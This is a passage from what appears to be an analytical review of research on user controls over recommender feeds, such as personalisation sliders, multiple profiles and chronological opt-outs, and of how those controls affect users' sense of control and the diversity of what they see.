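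The comparison favoured the mock-up in several ways. People compared it with their general impression of many real platforms, including past frustrations with them. The mock-up had no working recommender, so it could not frustrate anyone with poor recommendations. Before the tour, the interviewers went through each person's earlier ratings and asked about their sense of control over existing systems, which may have suggested what the researchers hoped to improve. There was no comparison group that saw a different new design, so some of the increase may reflect the appeal of anything new.

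The ratings cover the whole mock-up, which also included an activity diary, labels showing which data was behind each post, and controls over the data itself. They can't show how much the slider or the modes contributed. The best evidence for that comes from asking people which single feature they would keep. Seven chose Adventure Content, which includes the slider, seven chose Personal Modes, and only five votes went to anything else.

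The participants were probably more interested in such settings than most people are. The researchers recruited them through snowball sampling, in which participants help recruit others. Their average age was 28. Twelve were students, mostly in subjects such as computer science, information science and communication, and most of the others worked in technology or design.

Even this group had doubts about Personal Modes. Six people thought users might avoid the modes if they took too much time or were hard to find or understand, and seven preferred to start with ready-made modes. One worried that people would always stay in their favourite mode and end up with an even narrower feed, and two worried about contamination between modes.

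One person thought setting times for unfamiliar content fitted their needs perfectly, but five disliked fixed times. One of the five said that most people don't open these apps on a schedule, and wanted a quick button in the feed instead.

Some participants suggested merging Adventure and Disruption into one slider, with random content at one end and challenging content at the other. This would be simpler, but only Disruption relies on the user profile, so someone who moved the slider to avoid personalisation could end up with content personalised in a different way.

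### Which part of the system people want to control

A user can control what goes into a recommender, how it selects items, or what happens to the finished list. In *Designing for the Better by Taking Users into Account*, Harambam, Makhortykh and colleagues (2019) asked four focus groups, with a total of 21 Dutch news readers aged 20 to 65, to compare these options. The researchers demonstrated a prototype news site that updated its recommendations immediately when the settings changed. The articles contained only placeholder text so that participants would concentrate on the controls.

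| What users control | How it worked in the prototype | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Sliders for topics, next to a summary of the user's reading history | Mostly positive, with questions about how the history and sliders interact |
| Process | A choice of six algorithms | Enthusiastic, with questions about how the algorithms worked |
| Output | Filters and sliders for reordering the finished list | Least popular, but useful to some |

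People liked the choice of algorithms because a single click changed the whole list. Three of the six algorithms had technical descriptions, and the other three were recommender personae called the Explorer, the Diplomat and the Wizard. Some people found the personae more inviting, while others wanted to know exactly what they did. One person still felt that someone else was making the decisions, since the designers had determined what counted as "broad" news. Any ready-made profile has this limitation, because the provider decides what serves the goal the user has chosen.

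The topic sliders appealed to people who wanted to change their habits. One person liked seeing what they had read next to a control for what they thought they should read, such as more articles about art. But the groups weren't sure whether the system would still take old articles into account if someone who had read a lot about politics turned the politics slider all the way down. One person said it would be very strange if it did. A proportional opt-out avoids some of this confusion because the non-personalised items don't depend on reading history.

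Reordering the finished list gave people the least sense of control, since they could change the ranking but not the recommendations. Some still valued it as a quick way to find, say, only the political news.

Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) found a similar difference between choosing an algorithm and changing its input in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a study of people's reluctance to use algorithms that perform better than humans. Some participants could decide how to use the algorithm's predictions (*outcome control*), while others could choose the algorithm or the information it used (*process control*).

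Choosing the algorithm reduced people's reluctance, but choosing the information did not. Outcome control also helped, although the results only partly confirmed those of earlier studies. Giving people both kinds of control worked no better than giving them one.

Switching between profiles that use different algorithms is a form of process control. A proportional opt-out is closer to outcome control, since the user decides how much of the algorithm's selection to accept. If the findings carry over to feeds, either control might make people more comfortable with personalisation, and offering both might add little. Whether they do is very uncertain, because the experiments measured people's willingness to rely on predictions when making decisions, which is quite different from wanting a say in which videos to watch.

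It is also unclear how often people would use these controls. One Dutch reader would choose between algorithms on a Saturday afternoon but not on weekdays. Another said having to open a menu each time would be "one click too far".

An experiment with 248 people supports these doubts. In *Out of control?*, Moeller, Löecherbach and colleagues (2023) had participants use a news recommender and gave some of them settings to adjust. The settings increased perceived control but not satisfaction, and people used them sparingly.

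One explanation is that people value having a control available even if they rarely use it. Two of the people Wu and colleagues interviewed said that knowing the options existed increased their trust, even if they didn't use them or weren't sure that they worked. Since few people changed their settings much, their recommendations may also have stayed about the same, which would explain why satisfaction didn't rise.

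The lack of extra satisfaction is disappointing if the controls are meant to give people feeds they like better. But if people should be able to influence what an algorithm shows them whether or not they enjoy their feeds more, a rarely used control can still be worthwhile, provided it works when someone needs it.

### What people can express and repair

In a first study of Pilot, a working feed control for Bluesky built by Goyal and colleagues, seven people spent about an hour building feeds from real posts. All seven felt they had more agency than on their usual platforms, but Goyal and colleagues treat this as an impression of the interface after a short session, not as evidence about longer use.

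In a second study, ten people compared three versions of Pilot:

- The **basic** version had four preference buttons on every post, including "prefer" and "rarely show".
- The **middle** version added filters for keywords and authors, an editable list of the user's stored preferences, and a box for requests in ordinary language. A language model turned each request into rules that the user could accept or reject.
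- The **full** version added rules that match posts by meaning, numerical weights, clickable topics inside posts, explanations of why a post appeared, and a history that let users undo changes.

All three versions used the same ranking method, and each person started every version with the same five sources of posts. The table shows how many of the ten people agreed with each of three statements.

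| | Basic | Middle | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| I could predict how the feed would change | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| I trusted the system's interpretation | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| The controls interfered with reading | 1 | 3 | 5 |

With so few people, a difference of one or two could easily be due to chance. Still, the interviews suggest why people might trust the middle version less. It showed them the rules they had made but not how those rules affected the feed. When a filter failed, they had to scroll through the feed and guess what had gone wrong.

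The order of the versions also seems to have mattered. Everyone began with the basic version. Of the five who tried the middle version second, three preferred it to the full one. Of the five who tried the full version second, four preferred it. People may have become attached to whichever of the two they saw first or, as Goyal and colleagues suggest, disliked losing features they had just learned to use.

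The buttons in the basic version often failed because people couldn't tell the system why they had pressed them. One participant pressed "rarely show" on posts in a language they couldn't read, and the system inferred that they disliked art and design. Matching by keyword caused different problems. Someone who wanted opinion articles pointed out that they aren't usually labelled "opinion". Another participant excluded a dietary term and got an empty feed, but the posts came back when they switched the rule to match by meaning.

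The clickable topics in the full version solved some of these problems. For example, one post was about both Elon Musk and podcasts, and a participant could ask for more of one and less of the other.

But none of the versions let people describe the feed as a whole. Six of the ten wanted more variety, a better balance, or a steady supply of unfamiliar posts, but couldn't ask for it directly. One wanted "maybe 10% of the algorithm not really listening to me", which a proportional opt-out with s set to 0.9 would provide.

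Some people also wanted multiple profiles. In the first study, people set different preferences for different feeds, and one participant compared this to keeping work and private life separate.

People in the second study usually noticed mistakes by reading the feed. Six found a problem this way, and each time the system had gone in the right direction but too far. One of them had pressed "prefer" on a handful of food posts and got a feed full of food. Participants then tried various repairs:

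| Repair | People who tried it |
|---|---|
| Editing or deleting a stored preference | 5 |
| Resetting or undoing changes | 4 |
| Correcting the language model's interpretation | 3 |
| Reacting to more posts and hoping the system would adjust | 3 |

Three participants knew how to fix a problem but didn't think it was worth the trouble. Another participant pressed "rarely show" on the wrong post, and when the post they had meant to hide came back, they thought the system was ignoring them. They said they would give up if this happened about two more times. The button worked, but the participant felt powerless because nothing showed them their mistake.

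Extra features did not necessarily make Pilot feel harder to use. Four people found a simpler version more demanding than one with more features, mostly because they were less sure what their actions would do or had to correct the results. One spent more time adjusting a version with more features but said it felt like less effort because they could be more precise.

Numerical weights were the most divisive feature. One participant liked pressing plus and minus because it was easier than thinking of the right word. Another complained that the weights left the "burden on my calibration" and had set one without looking at the number. A personalised share is probably easier to understand because it is a proportion, whereas a weight of +2 means little until the user has seen what it does. But users would still have to experiment to find the share they enjoy.

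Most people didn't want to experiment constantly. Five said that curating a feed conflicted with their reasons for opening it, such as relaxing. Seven expected to press the buttons on posts often but to open the list of stored preferences only every week or two. A slider that people set once and correct occasionally would fit this pattern better than profiles, which people have to keep switching between.

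### The illusion of control

One of the Dutch focus group participants said that if a news site introduced these controls, it would create only "an illusion of transparency and control". They argued that the company would still collect as much personal data as possible and use it to sell advertising.

This objection combines two concerns. The first is that a control may do little or nothing and still make people feel better. Several findings above make this plausible. Perceived control rose in the news experiment even though people hardly used the settings, and it may have risen in the experiment with 161 people even though the settings changed nothing. Design choices other than settings can matter too. *Am I in Control?* (Monge Roffarello and De Luca, 2026) reports that the way TikTok's feed scrolls affects how much control people feel they have.

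In the Dutch prototype, the Wizard offered "surprising news", and one participant who was interested in politics hoped it would find them an excellent review of a political film. Its name and short description were enough to suggest that it chose articles intelligently, but it put them in random order and so could not select surprises to suit this participant.

The second concern is that a control that works may still distract people from something more important. One participant in the mock-up study noticed that, with so many settings to adjust, she thought less about whether the company was selling her data and more about how to improve her feed. A proportional opt-out could have this effect, because it changes how much of the feed comes from the user profile without necessarily reducing the data the company collects.

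The usual reply to the first concern is that people can see for themselves whether a control works. The Dutch readers liked that the list changed as soon as someone clicked. In the second Pilot study, five people tested the system deliberately, for example by changing a preference and refreshing the feed. Companies also take a risk if they offer controls that don't work. One person told Wu and colleagues that a platform that promises control and doesn't deliver it will only make people more frustrated.

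This reply works best for large and immediate changes. If someone sets the personalised share to zero and still gets a feed full of their favourite hobby, they will notice that the control isn't working. Smaller changes are much harder to check, partly because most feeds show new posts at every refresh. A user who moves a broken slider from 0.8 to 0.7 will see a different feed and may well think the slider caused it.

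Labels on non-personalised posts would help, but the user would need patience. Suppose the system decides at random, post by post, whether to use the profile. To estimate the personalised share to within about 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a user at s = 0.7 would have to count

n = 4 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.1² = 84 posts

They would also have to trust the labels, which come from the same company as the slider. Contamination between profiles is even harder to spot, because it can build up over weeks and users never see what their feed would have looked like without it.

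The objection is a good reason not to treat higher ratings as proof that people have more control. It is a weaker argument against offering the controls, because researchers can test whether they work. The second concern is about data collection, which even a slider that works may leave unchanged. To address it, a platform would have to let people limit what it stores.

### How to test effective control

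In *Measuring the benefit of increased transparency and control in news recommendation*, Tintarev, Knijnenburg and Willemsen (2024) note that researchers seldom test these tools in live news systems, which makes their real benefits hard to measure.

Researchers could test a proportional opt-out with copied accounts, as Kaplan and colleagues did on TikTok. They would make several copies of an account with an established history, leave two at s = 1, and give the others different settings. They would then load the feed on all the copies at the same time.

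Even the two copies with the same setting would probably see somewhat different posts. Suppose they have 80 posts out of 100 in common. If the slider works, a copy at s = 0.7 should share roughly 0.7 × 80 = 56 posts with a fully personalised copy. If it shares 78, the slider has hardly done anything. In general,

delivered share ≈ overlap with a fully personalised copy / overlap between two fully personalised copies

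This assumes that the non-personalised posts rarely appear in the personalised feed, so the method would work better for random posts than for popular ones. A company could measure the share more directly by recording how it selected each post.

Comparing the delivered share at several settings shows how strong the control is:

| Setting | Delivered share: accurate slider | Delivered share: weak slider | Delivered share: dummy slider |
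|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Delivered change as a share of requested change | 100% | 30% | 0% |

The researchers should also record where the non-personalised posts appear, since this test would not detect a feed that puts them all at the bottom. They could repeat the measurement after a few weeks of use to see whether the personalised part has narrowed, then move the slider back to 1 to see whether the old feed returns.

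For multiple profiles, the main thing to measure is contamination, meaning whether activity in one profile affects the feed in another. Researchers could copy an account that has a work profile and a gaming profile, then watch 100 gaming videos under the gaming profile in one copy and leave that profile alone in the other. If the two work feeds then differ by more than the work feeds of two untouched copies normally do, the gaming videos have affected the work profile.

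These tests show whether a setting works as described, but not whether people can use it to get what they want. To test that, researchers could ask participants to describe their ideal feed in advance, for example three-quarters familiar posts and one-quarter unfamiliar ones. Participants would then adjust the controls while the researchers measured how close they got, how long they took, and whether they noticed and fixed mistakes. Pilot would suit such a study because it can apply different rules to the same stored pool of up to 2,000 posts, so researchers could rank the pool with and without a rule and see which posts moved.

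An experiment could also separate the effect of what a slider does from the effect of merely having one. One group would get no slider, a second a dummy slider, and a third a working slider. If the second group feels more in control than the first, the slider's presence alone increases people's sense of control. If the third feels more in control than the second, people are responding to what the slider does.

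Each of the three groups would need about 145 people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points on the five-point scale. That is assuming ratings vary as much as they did in the mock-up study, where ratings of control over existing systems had a standard deviation of 0.91. The experiment should also run for several weeks, because people may like a dummy slider at first but find it annoying after a week or two.

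## Whether users with these controls see more varied content

A working slider gives users the feed they choose, which may not be a more varied one. Most of the evidence on what users choose comes from features closely related to multiple profiles and the proportional opt-out, such as sliders for political stance, diversity settings on film sites, and chronological feeds assigned in experiments.

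### Sliders for political news

Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, gave 51 people a political news recommender with two sliders for each of 11 topics, such as abortion, guns and taxes. One slider set how liberal or conservative the articles on a topic should be, and the other set how much of the feed the topic should take up. The sliders also showed what the system was currently recommending, so users could see, for example, that their articles on taxes leaned left. A control group of 51 people used the same recommender without sliders. Both groups could vote articles up or down.

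The researchers recruited American voters on a crowdwork site in late 2021. The system started from each person's answers to a questionnaire about their opinions and interests, and learned from their votes on 30 articles, which took about an hour. It drew on about 35,000 articles. Each had a stance rating from −2 (extremely liberal) to +2 (extremely conservative), and the five ratings were about equally common.

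At the start and end of the session, the researchers looked at the 200 articles that the system ranked highest for each person. They measured extremeness as the average rating without its sign, so −2 and +2 both count as 2. For diversity they used entropy:

diversity = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₅ log p₅) / log 5

Here p₁ to p₅ are the shares of articles with each of the five ratings. The result is 0 if all the articles have the same rating and 1 if the five ratings are equally common, so it behaves much like the Gini-Simpson index.

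The table shows how the two measures changed. For each measure, the researchers divided the 102 people into three equal groups according to the starting value for their recommendations.

| Starting level | Extremeness: sliders | Extremeness: votes only | Diversity: sliders | Diversity: votes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | +0.15 | −0.12 | About 0 | About 0 |
| Medium | −0.43 | −0.12 | −0.12 | −0.27 |
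| High | −0.40 | −0.01 | −0.37 | −0.24 |
| Everyone | −0.20 | −0.08 | −0.17 | −0.16 |

Among people with sliders, those who started with moderately or very extreme news generally moved to milder news, while those who started with mild news moved to slightly more extreme news. Liu and colleagues suggest that users may be looking for a "sweet spot" of extremeness.

Each of these groups had only about 17 people with sliders and 17 without. The differences in extremeness between those with and without sliders were statistically significant by the usual standard (p-values between 0.02 and 0.04), but not by the stricter one the researchers calculated to allow for testing several groups. Across all participants, the difference between sliders and votes could easily be due to chance.

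Diversity fell by almost exactly the same amount with and without sliders, so the sliders probably weren't the main reason many people who moved towards the centre ended up with a narrower range of views. Each vote gave the system more information about what the person liked, and it recommended more of the same. Among people who started with moderately diverse news, sliders may have slowed the decline.

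### How a feed can become both milder and narrower

It may seem odd that a feed can lose its extreme articles and its variety together. Three invented feeds show how this happens:

| | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | Average stance | Extremeness | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly liberal | 60% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 5% | −1.25 | 1.55 | 0.72 |
| Mostly neutral | 0% | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
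| Even mix | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0 | 1.20 | 1.00 |

Someone who switches from the mostly liberal feed to the mostly neutral one sees much less extreme news, but also loses the few strongly conservative articles they used to get. An even mix is more varied than either feed and also fairly extreme, because two-fifths of its articles come from the ends of the scale.

The mostly neutral feed and the even mix have the same average stance, so users can't choose between them with a slider that sets the average. A user who drags it to the centre to hear from both sides may get articles from neither. Liu and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest letting people ask for both liberal and conservative articles on a topic, although this would make already complicated controls harder to use.

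A narrower range of ratings doesn't always mean that users learn less about opposing views. A neutral article may explain both sides of an argument, so someone who reads ten of them could learn more about the other side than someone who reads five angry columns from each side. The diversity score doesn't measure this because it treats each article as a single point on the scale.

Participants were poor judges of how varied their news was. Both groups agreed that they had seen diverse perspectives, but far fewer people in the control group still agreed after the researchers showed them a chart of the stances of the articles they had been reading. People with sliders said they had learned more about how news recommenders work, but they enjoyed the system less.

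### Switching between familiar and varied films

Slokom and Bellogin gave 22 people in six countries a simpler choice. For 53 days, participants could switch at any time between an ordinary personalised list of recommendations and a more diverse one, both drawn from a catalogue of 8,807 titles. The system was federated, so each person's viewing history stayed on their device. The device trained a model on that history and sent only the changes in the model, with random noise added, to a server that combined them with everyone else's.

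The diverse list contained 60% genre-diverse content and 40% personalised items. To build it, the system used Maximal Marginal Relevance, a method that fills a list one item at a time and penalises items that resemble those already on it. In its standard form, it picks the item with the highest value of

λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity to the most similar item already chosen

Suppose the list already contains a thriller. A second thriller has a relevance of 0.85 for this user and a similarity of 0.8 to the first, while a comedy has a relevance of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.1. At λ = 1, only relevance counts, so the second thriller is added next. At λ = 0.4, the thriller scores 0.34 − 0.48 = −0.14 and the comedy scores 0.24 − 0.06 = 0.18, so the comedy is added next. The thriller scores higher whenever λ is above about 0.74.

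Slokom and Bellogin don't specify whether 60/40 is a quota of items or the weights in this formula. Either way, the method normally takes relevance to the user into account even when it picks something different, so the diverse list is a more varied personalised feed, not a proportional opt-out with s at 0.4.

The ordinary list had a slightly higher click rate (65.37%, against 62.07% for the diverse one), and Slokom and Bellogin conclude that users prefer personalisation when they have a choice. The gap is too small to support this. The study logged 1,867 recommendations, and even if they were split evenly between the two lists, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven. The uncertainty is greater still because the clicks came from only 22 people, each with their own habits.

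A click rate also can't show whether people watched more varied films. Someone who clicks on 65 thrillers out of 100 items has a higher rate than someone who clicks on 62 films from ten genres, but much lower consumption diversity. The rate doesn't show whether people benefited either, because they may click on a familiar title and abandon it after ten minutes, or click on an unfamiliar one and discover a favourite director. People also chose when to switch lists, so they may have used the diverse list mainly when nothing on the ordinary one appealed to them, which would make the two rates hard to compare.

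The participants changed their settings 248 times in total, or about 11 times each, although this count includes changes to the display and to explanations as well as switches between lists. Knowing how much time they spent with each list would indicate their preferences more directly.

### A diversity slider on MovieLens

*Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* (Sun, Akella and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger experiment on MovieLens, the site whose users could also switch between algorithms. The study began with interviews of 17 regular users. Of the 16 who discussed whether the site had ever "pigeonholed" them with recommendations that were too narrow, 12 thought it had. Most of those who said how they felt about this were neutral, because a narrow list can be useful when someone knows what they want. Ten of the 17 wanted to find films they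 had never heard of but would enjoy.

The researchers then ran a six-week experiment with 1,859 active users in late 2022. They assigned each person at random to one of three versions of the site:

- The **carousel** version had a row of broad recommendations at the top of the home page.
- The **slider** version had a similar row and a slider with five levels of diversity, which returned to level 3 each time the user logged in.
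- The **control** version had no new features.

To make the levels, the researchers used descriptive tags to sort all the films into 24 groups. At level 1, a page of 24 films came from five similar groups. Each further level added about five groups, until level 5 showed one film from every group. The carousel version always used level 5. All the films shown came from the user's personalised candidates, so the slider changed the feed's variety but kept the personalised share at 1.

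The Gini-Simpson index for such a page, with the 24 groups as topics, would be about 0.80 at level 1, 0.92 at level 3 and 0.96 at level 5. A user who moved from the default to the maximum would therefore add rather little diversity by this measure. (The index treats all groups as equally different, so it understates how much the films at level 1 have in common.)

People rarely used the slider. Those whose past ratings covered a wide range of films used it an average of 0.93 times over the six weeks, and those whose ratings covered a narrower range used it 0.67 times. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of having a slider than about the effect of using one. In the study of political news, by contrast, the system took people to the sliders after every five votes, whether or not they wanted to adjust anything.

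Sun and colleagues measured consumption diversity as the average distance between the films a person rated during the experiment, with a higher figure meaning more variety:

| Past ratings | Carousel | Slider | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.344 | 0.364 | 0.346 |
| Narrow | 0.380 | 0.344 | 0.365 |

They report no significant effect of either new version on this measure. The slider group was slightly above the control group among people with broad past ratings and slightly below it among the rest, as one might expect if the differences were random. The measure also seems quite noisy. In the control group, people with supposedly narrow tastes rated a more varied set of films than people with broad ones, probably because many users rated only a handful of films in six weeks. People can also rate films they saw years ago, so new ratings don't necessarily reflect what the recommendations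 led them to watch.

Some other habits did change among people with narrow past ratings. Those with the slider logged in more often than the control group (8.3 times compared with 5.7). In the three months after the researchers removed the slider, its former users also opened more film pages per session (2.4 compared with 1.7). Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that the slider encouraged exploration. But the number of pages opened doesn't show how varied they were, and the researchers compared so many measures and groups that a few differences would probably have appeared by chance.

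In a follow-up survey, people were slightly happier with the carousel than with the slider. The researchers infer that users would rather receive a diverse list than adjust a slider to get one. An automatic row of unfamiliar films may therefore increase exposure diversity more than a slider that most people ignore. But it gives users less control, since the site decides how unfamiliar the films should be.

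### Commands tested on old data

*User-controllable Recommendation Against Filter Bubbles* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes a system designed to help people escape feeds that keep showing them the same kind of item. It would warn users when their recommendations had become too narrow and let them respond with commands such as "more items in this category" or "less of my usual category". It would also accept commands about groups of people, so a 30-year-old could ask for more of what teenagers like.

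The system has to stop the user's history from overriding the command. It does this in two steps. It first calculates each item's score with and without the part of the user profile that it has learned from that individual's behaviour, and takes a weighted average:

adjusted score = (1 − α) × score with history + α × score without history

The system then adds a bonus of 2β to items in the category the user asked for and β to all others. Suppose a reader of thrillers asks for romance. A thriller scores 0.80 with the reader's history and 0.50 without it, and a romance scores 0.60 and 0.55. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the thriller gets 0.65 + 0.10 = 0.75 and the romance gets 0.575 + 0.20 = 0.775, so the romance now comes first. If the user asks for "less of my usual category", the system gives no bonus to items in that category and adds β to all others.

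Nobody used these commands in the tests. The researchers took existing records of what people had watched, read and rated, and picked out those whose favourite category had changed between the earlier and later parts of the record. They then assumed that these people would have given the matching command. For book readers on Amazon, the top ten recommendations changed as follows:

| Version | Share from the old favourite category | Categories in the top ten | Share of later favourites found |
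|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recommender | 53.5% | 3.02 | 1.2% |
| Old favourite pushed down | 0.3% | 3.02 | 1.8% |
| Old favourite pushed down, predicted new interests pushed up | 2.1% | 2.08 | 1.7% |
| Requested category pushed up | 0.2% | 1.00 | 3.3% |

When simulated users asked for a category, nearly all of them got ten books, all from that category. Their feeds changed but stayed narrow. This counted as a success because, as the last column shows, the system found almost three times as many of the books that these readers went on to like. However, the system had an unfair advantage, because the researchers took the requested category from the same later records that they used to check the results.

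Pushing down the old favourite without promoting anything in its place left the number of categories unchanged. This suggests that "less of this" is a safer instruction than "more of that" for someone who wants variety. Asking for a category reduced variety much less for films, where the number of categories in the top ten fell only from 8.7 to 8.1. Most of those films belonged to several categories, so a list of ten romances could also include comedies, dramas and war films.

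### What happens when people leave the algorithmic feed

A chronological feed is one form of full opt-out, and three field experiments have compared it with a platform's usual algorithmic feed.

*Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) followed 243 American X users for three weeks in late 2023. A browser extension recorded the posts on their screens. In the first week, they used X as normal. In the second, the extension restricted half of them to the algorithmic For You feed and half to the chronological Following feed. The two groups swapped feeds in the third week.

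Links to news sites appeared in 3.26% of posts in the chronological feed and 0.94% in the algorithmic one, but the news in the chronological feed was also more one-sided. To measure how well an outlet matched a reader's views, the researchers multiplied the reader's ideology, from −3 to +3, by the outlet's political bias, from −42 to +42. An extremely liberal reader (−3) who sees a link to the *New York Times* (−8.13) gets a score of 24.39, and a slightly conservative one (+1) gets −8.13. The average score was 2.82 points higher in the chronological feed, and the outlets were 1.22 points further from the centre. Both differences are fairly small, but they count against the common idea that algorithms are the reason people see mostly like-minded sources. People choose whom to follow, and the French Twitter data showed that the result can be very partisan.

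Participants hardly changed their opinions of the platform or the news on it. They were slightly more satisfied in the first week, when their use was unrestricted (3.38 out of 5), than with either feed alone (3.23 and 3.21). They may have missed being able to switch, since 43% of them saw posts from both feeds that week without being asked to. Growing tired of the study may also explain the drop, because the unrestricted week always came first. Two-thirds of the posts they saw that week came from other parts of X, such as individual profiles, which neither a slider nor a choice of feeds would necessarily affect.

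Researchers working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, moved a sample of consenting users on both platforms to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports that these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Switching feeds did not significantly change how polarised they were or how much they knew about politics.

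Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, looked at people moving in both directions. In the summer of 2023, they assigned American X users at random to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Before it began, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. Some participants also installed an extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their feeds:

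| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| With liberal content | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| With conservative content | 14.6% | 17.1% |

The algorithmic feed gave Democrats a little more political variety than the chronological feed and made almost no difference for Republicans and independents. Among Democrats, conservative posts made up 5.4% of political content in the chronological feed and 9.3% in the algorithmic one. With liberal and conservative as the only two categories, this raises the Gini-Simpson diversity index from 0.10 to 0.17. For Republicans and independents, the conservative share rose from 52.4% to 54.2%, which leaves the index at about 0.50.

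The three-week study on X also found less like-minded news in the algorithmic feed. But that study judged political content only by links to news outlets, so it would have missed most posts by activists. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm promoted activists in general, especially those on the user's own side. A feed can therefore contain both a more balanced mix of news sources and more posts by partisan activists, so whether it counts as more diverse depends on which the researcher measures.

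### Why turning the algorithm off didn't reverse its effects

People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became somewhat more conservative in their views on current issues. For example, 25.2% of them thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. On a combined index of political attitudes, the difference was 0.12 standard deviations. The change seems to have come mostly from Republicans and independents. The views of people who switched from the algorithmic to the chronological feed did not shift in either direction. Neither switch affected how people felt about the opposing party.

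Gauthier and colleagues trace much of this asymmetry to the accounts people followed. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed were more likely to start following conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts was about 9 percentage points higher in their chronological feeds than in the feeds of people who had never switched.

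A full opt-out may not give users the feed they would have had without the algorithm, because someone who turns personalisation off after three years still follows the accounts they found through its recommendations.

Another possible explanation is that people who choose a chronological feed respond differently to the algorithm. The 24% who started on the chronological feed had chosen it, since the algorithmic feed was the default. They were slightly older and more likely to have been to college, though adjusting for such differences didn't change the results. They may also have differed in ways the survey didn't measure, such as how much they wanted to control what they saw.

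### Why a 70% setting needs its own test

These experiments compare feeds at the two ends of the scale. For several reasons, a feed with a personalised share of 0.7 might not have 70% of the effect of a fully personalised one.

Under the mixing formula, diversity doesn't change in a straight line between a fully personalised feed and one made up only of followed accounts. Someone whose personalised feed is mostly football and whose followed accounts mostly post about local politics would get the most variety somewhere in the middle.

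Effects that build up over time are also hard to scale down. Suppose a fully personalised feed would show someone 100 posts by a certain activist over a few months, and each post has the same small chance, q, of persuading them to follow that person. After n posts, the chance that they have done so is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If the number of posts falls in line with the personalised share, the results are as follows:

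| Personalised share (s) | Posts seen (n) | Chance of following, q = 1% | Chance of following, q = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 0.7 | 70 | 51% | 97% |
| 0.3 | 30 | 26% | 79% |
| 0.0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

With very persuasive posts, cutting the personalised share to 0.3 removes only a fifth of the effect. Once the person follows the activist, the activist's posts can keep appearing at any setting that includes followed accounts. The direction of the change may matter too. Gauthier and colleagues' results suggest that someone who lowers s from 1 to 0.7 could end up with different content and opinions from someone who raises it from 0 to 0.7.

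Switching to a chronological feed changes more than the share of personalised posts, as in the earlier comparison of X's two feeds. If a slider filled 30% of a feed with random or popular posts, neither feed in these experiments would match what it added. Users might also respond differently to a slider. They spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram when the whole feed was chronological, but if only three posts in ten were unfamiliar, they might skip those three and scroll for as long as before.

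Experiments with partial changes have had mixed results. The collaboration with Meta also showed people less content from like-minded sources, without replacing the whole feed, and this did not change their political attitudes, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*. An independent team used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down on X. Beckwith, in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*, reports that even small changes in people's exposure to these posts affected their feelings about the opposing party within days. A small change to the right posts may do more than replacing the whole feed, so the number of posts a slider replaces is probably a poor guide to its effect.

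### Does control widen or narrow what people see?

Two groups of communication researchers have published experiments that seem to support opposite views of how people would use better controls over their feeds. One view is that people want more variety than their feeds give them and would ask for it. The other is that they would filter out whatever they disagree with.

Ivan Dylko and his colleagues surveyed people about their political attitudes and, a month later, had them browse a political website with liberal and conservative articles. They randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of the site. Users could customise the first themselves, the second customised itself using their survey answers, the third did both, and the fourth was the same for everyone. The University at Buffalo's *Study finds customized content on political websites hurts democracy* (2017) reports that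 customisation led people to read more articles they agreed with and fewer that challenged them. The effect was strongest among moderates, which is a concern because they might otherwise have read the widest range of articles.

Michael Beam reached a more optimistic conclusion from a national survey that he analysed with Gerald Kosicki. Americans who used personalised news systems reported reading more sources and categories of news than other people, according to Washington State University. This is weak evidence that personalisation broadens reading, since people who are interested in news are more likely to set up a personalised news page and to read widely anyway. Respondents may also have misjudged what they read, as Liu and colleagues' participants did.

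*Automating the News*, Beam's experiment with adults in Ohio, is more informative. It used a simulated election news site to compare computer-generated recommendations with ones that users customised themselves. Personalised systems increased people's tendency to choose news that matched their views, as in Dylko's study. But people who customised their own recommendations saw significantly more opposing news.

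The two experiments can both be right, because they make different comparisons. Suppose that four in ten articles people read on an ordinary site challenge their views, compared with three in ten on a site they customise themselves and two in ten on one customised automatically. Dylko would find that customisation narrows what people read compared with the ordinary site, and Beam would find that user control broadens it compared with automatic customisation. In a later paper, *Impact of Customizability Technology on Political Polarization*, Dylko, Dolgov and colleagues (2018) found that letting users make changes weakened the link between automatic customisation and one-sided reading, which fits this explanation.

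Without these controls, most people who use social media today get an automatically personalised feed, so Beam's comparison is more relevant to them. Dylko's comparison matters more for a news site that currently shows everyone the same front page and is considering adding personal settings.

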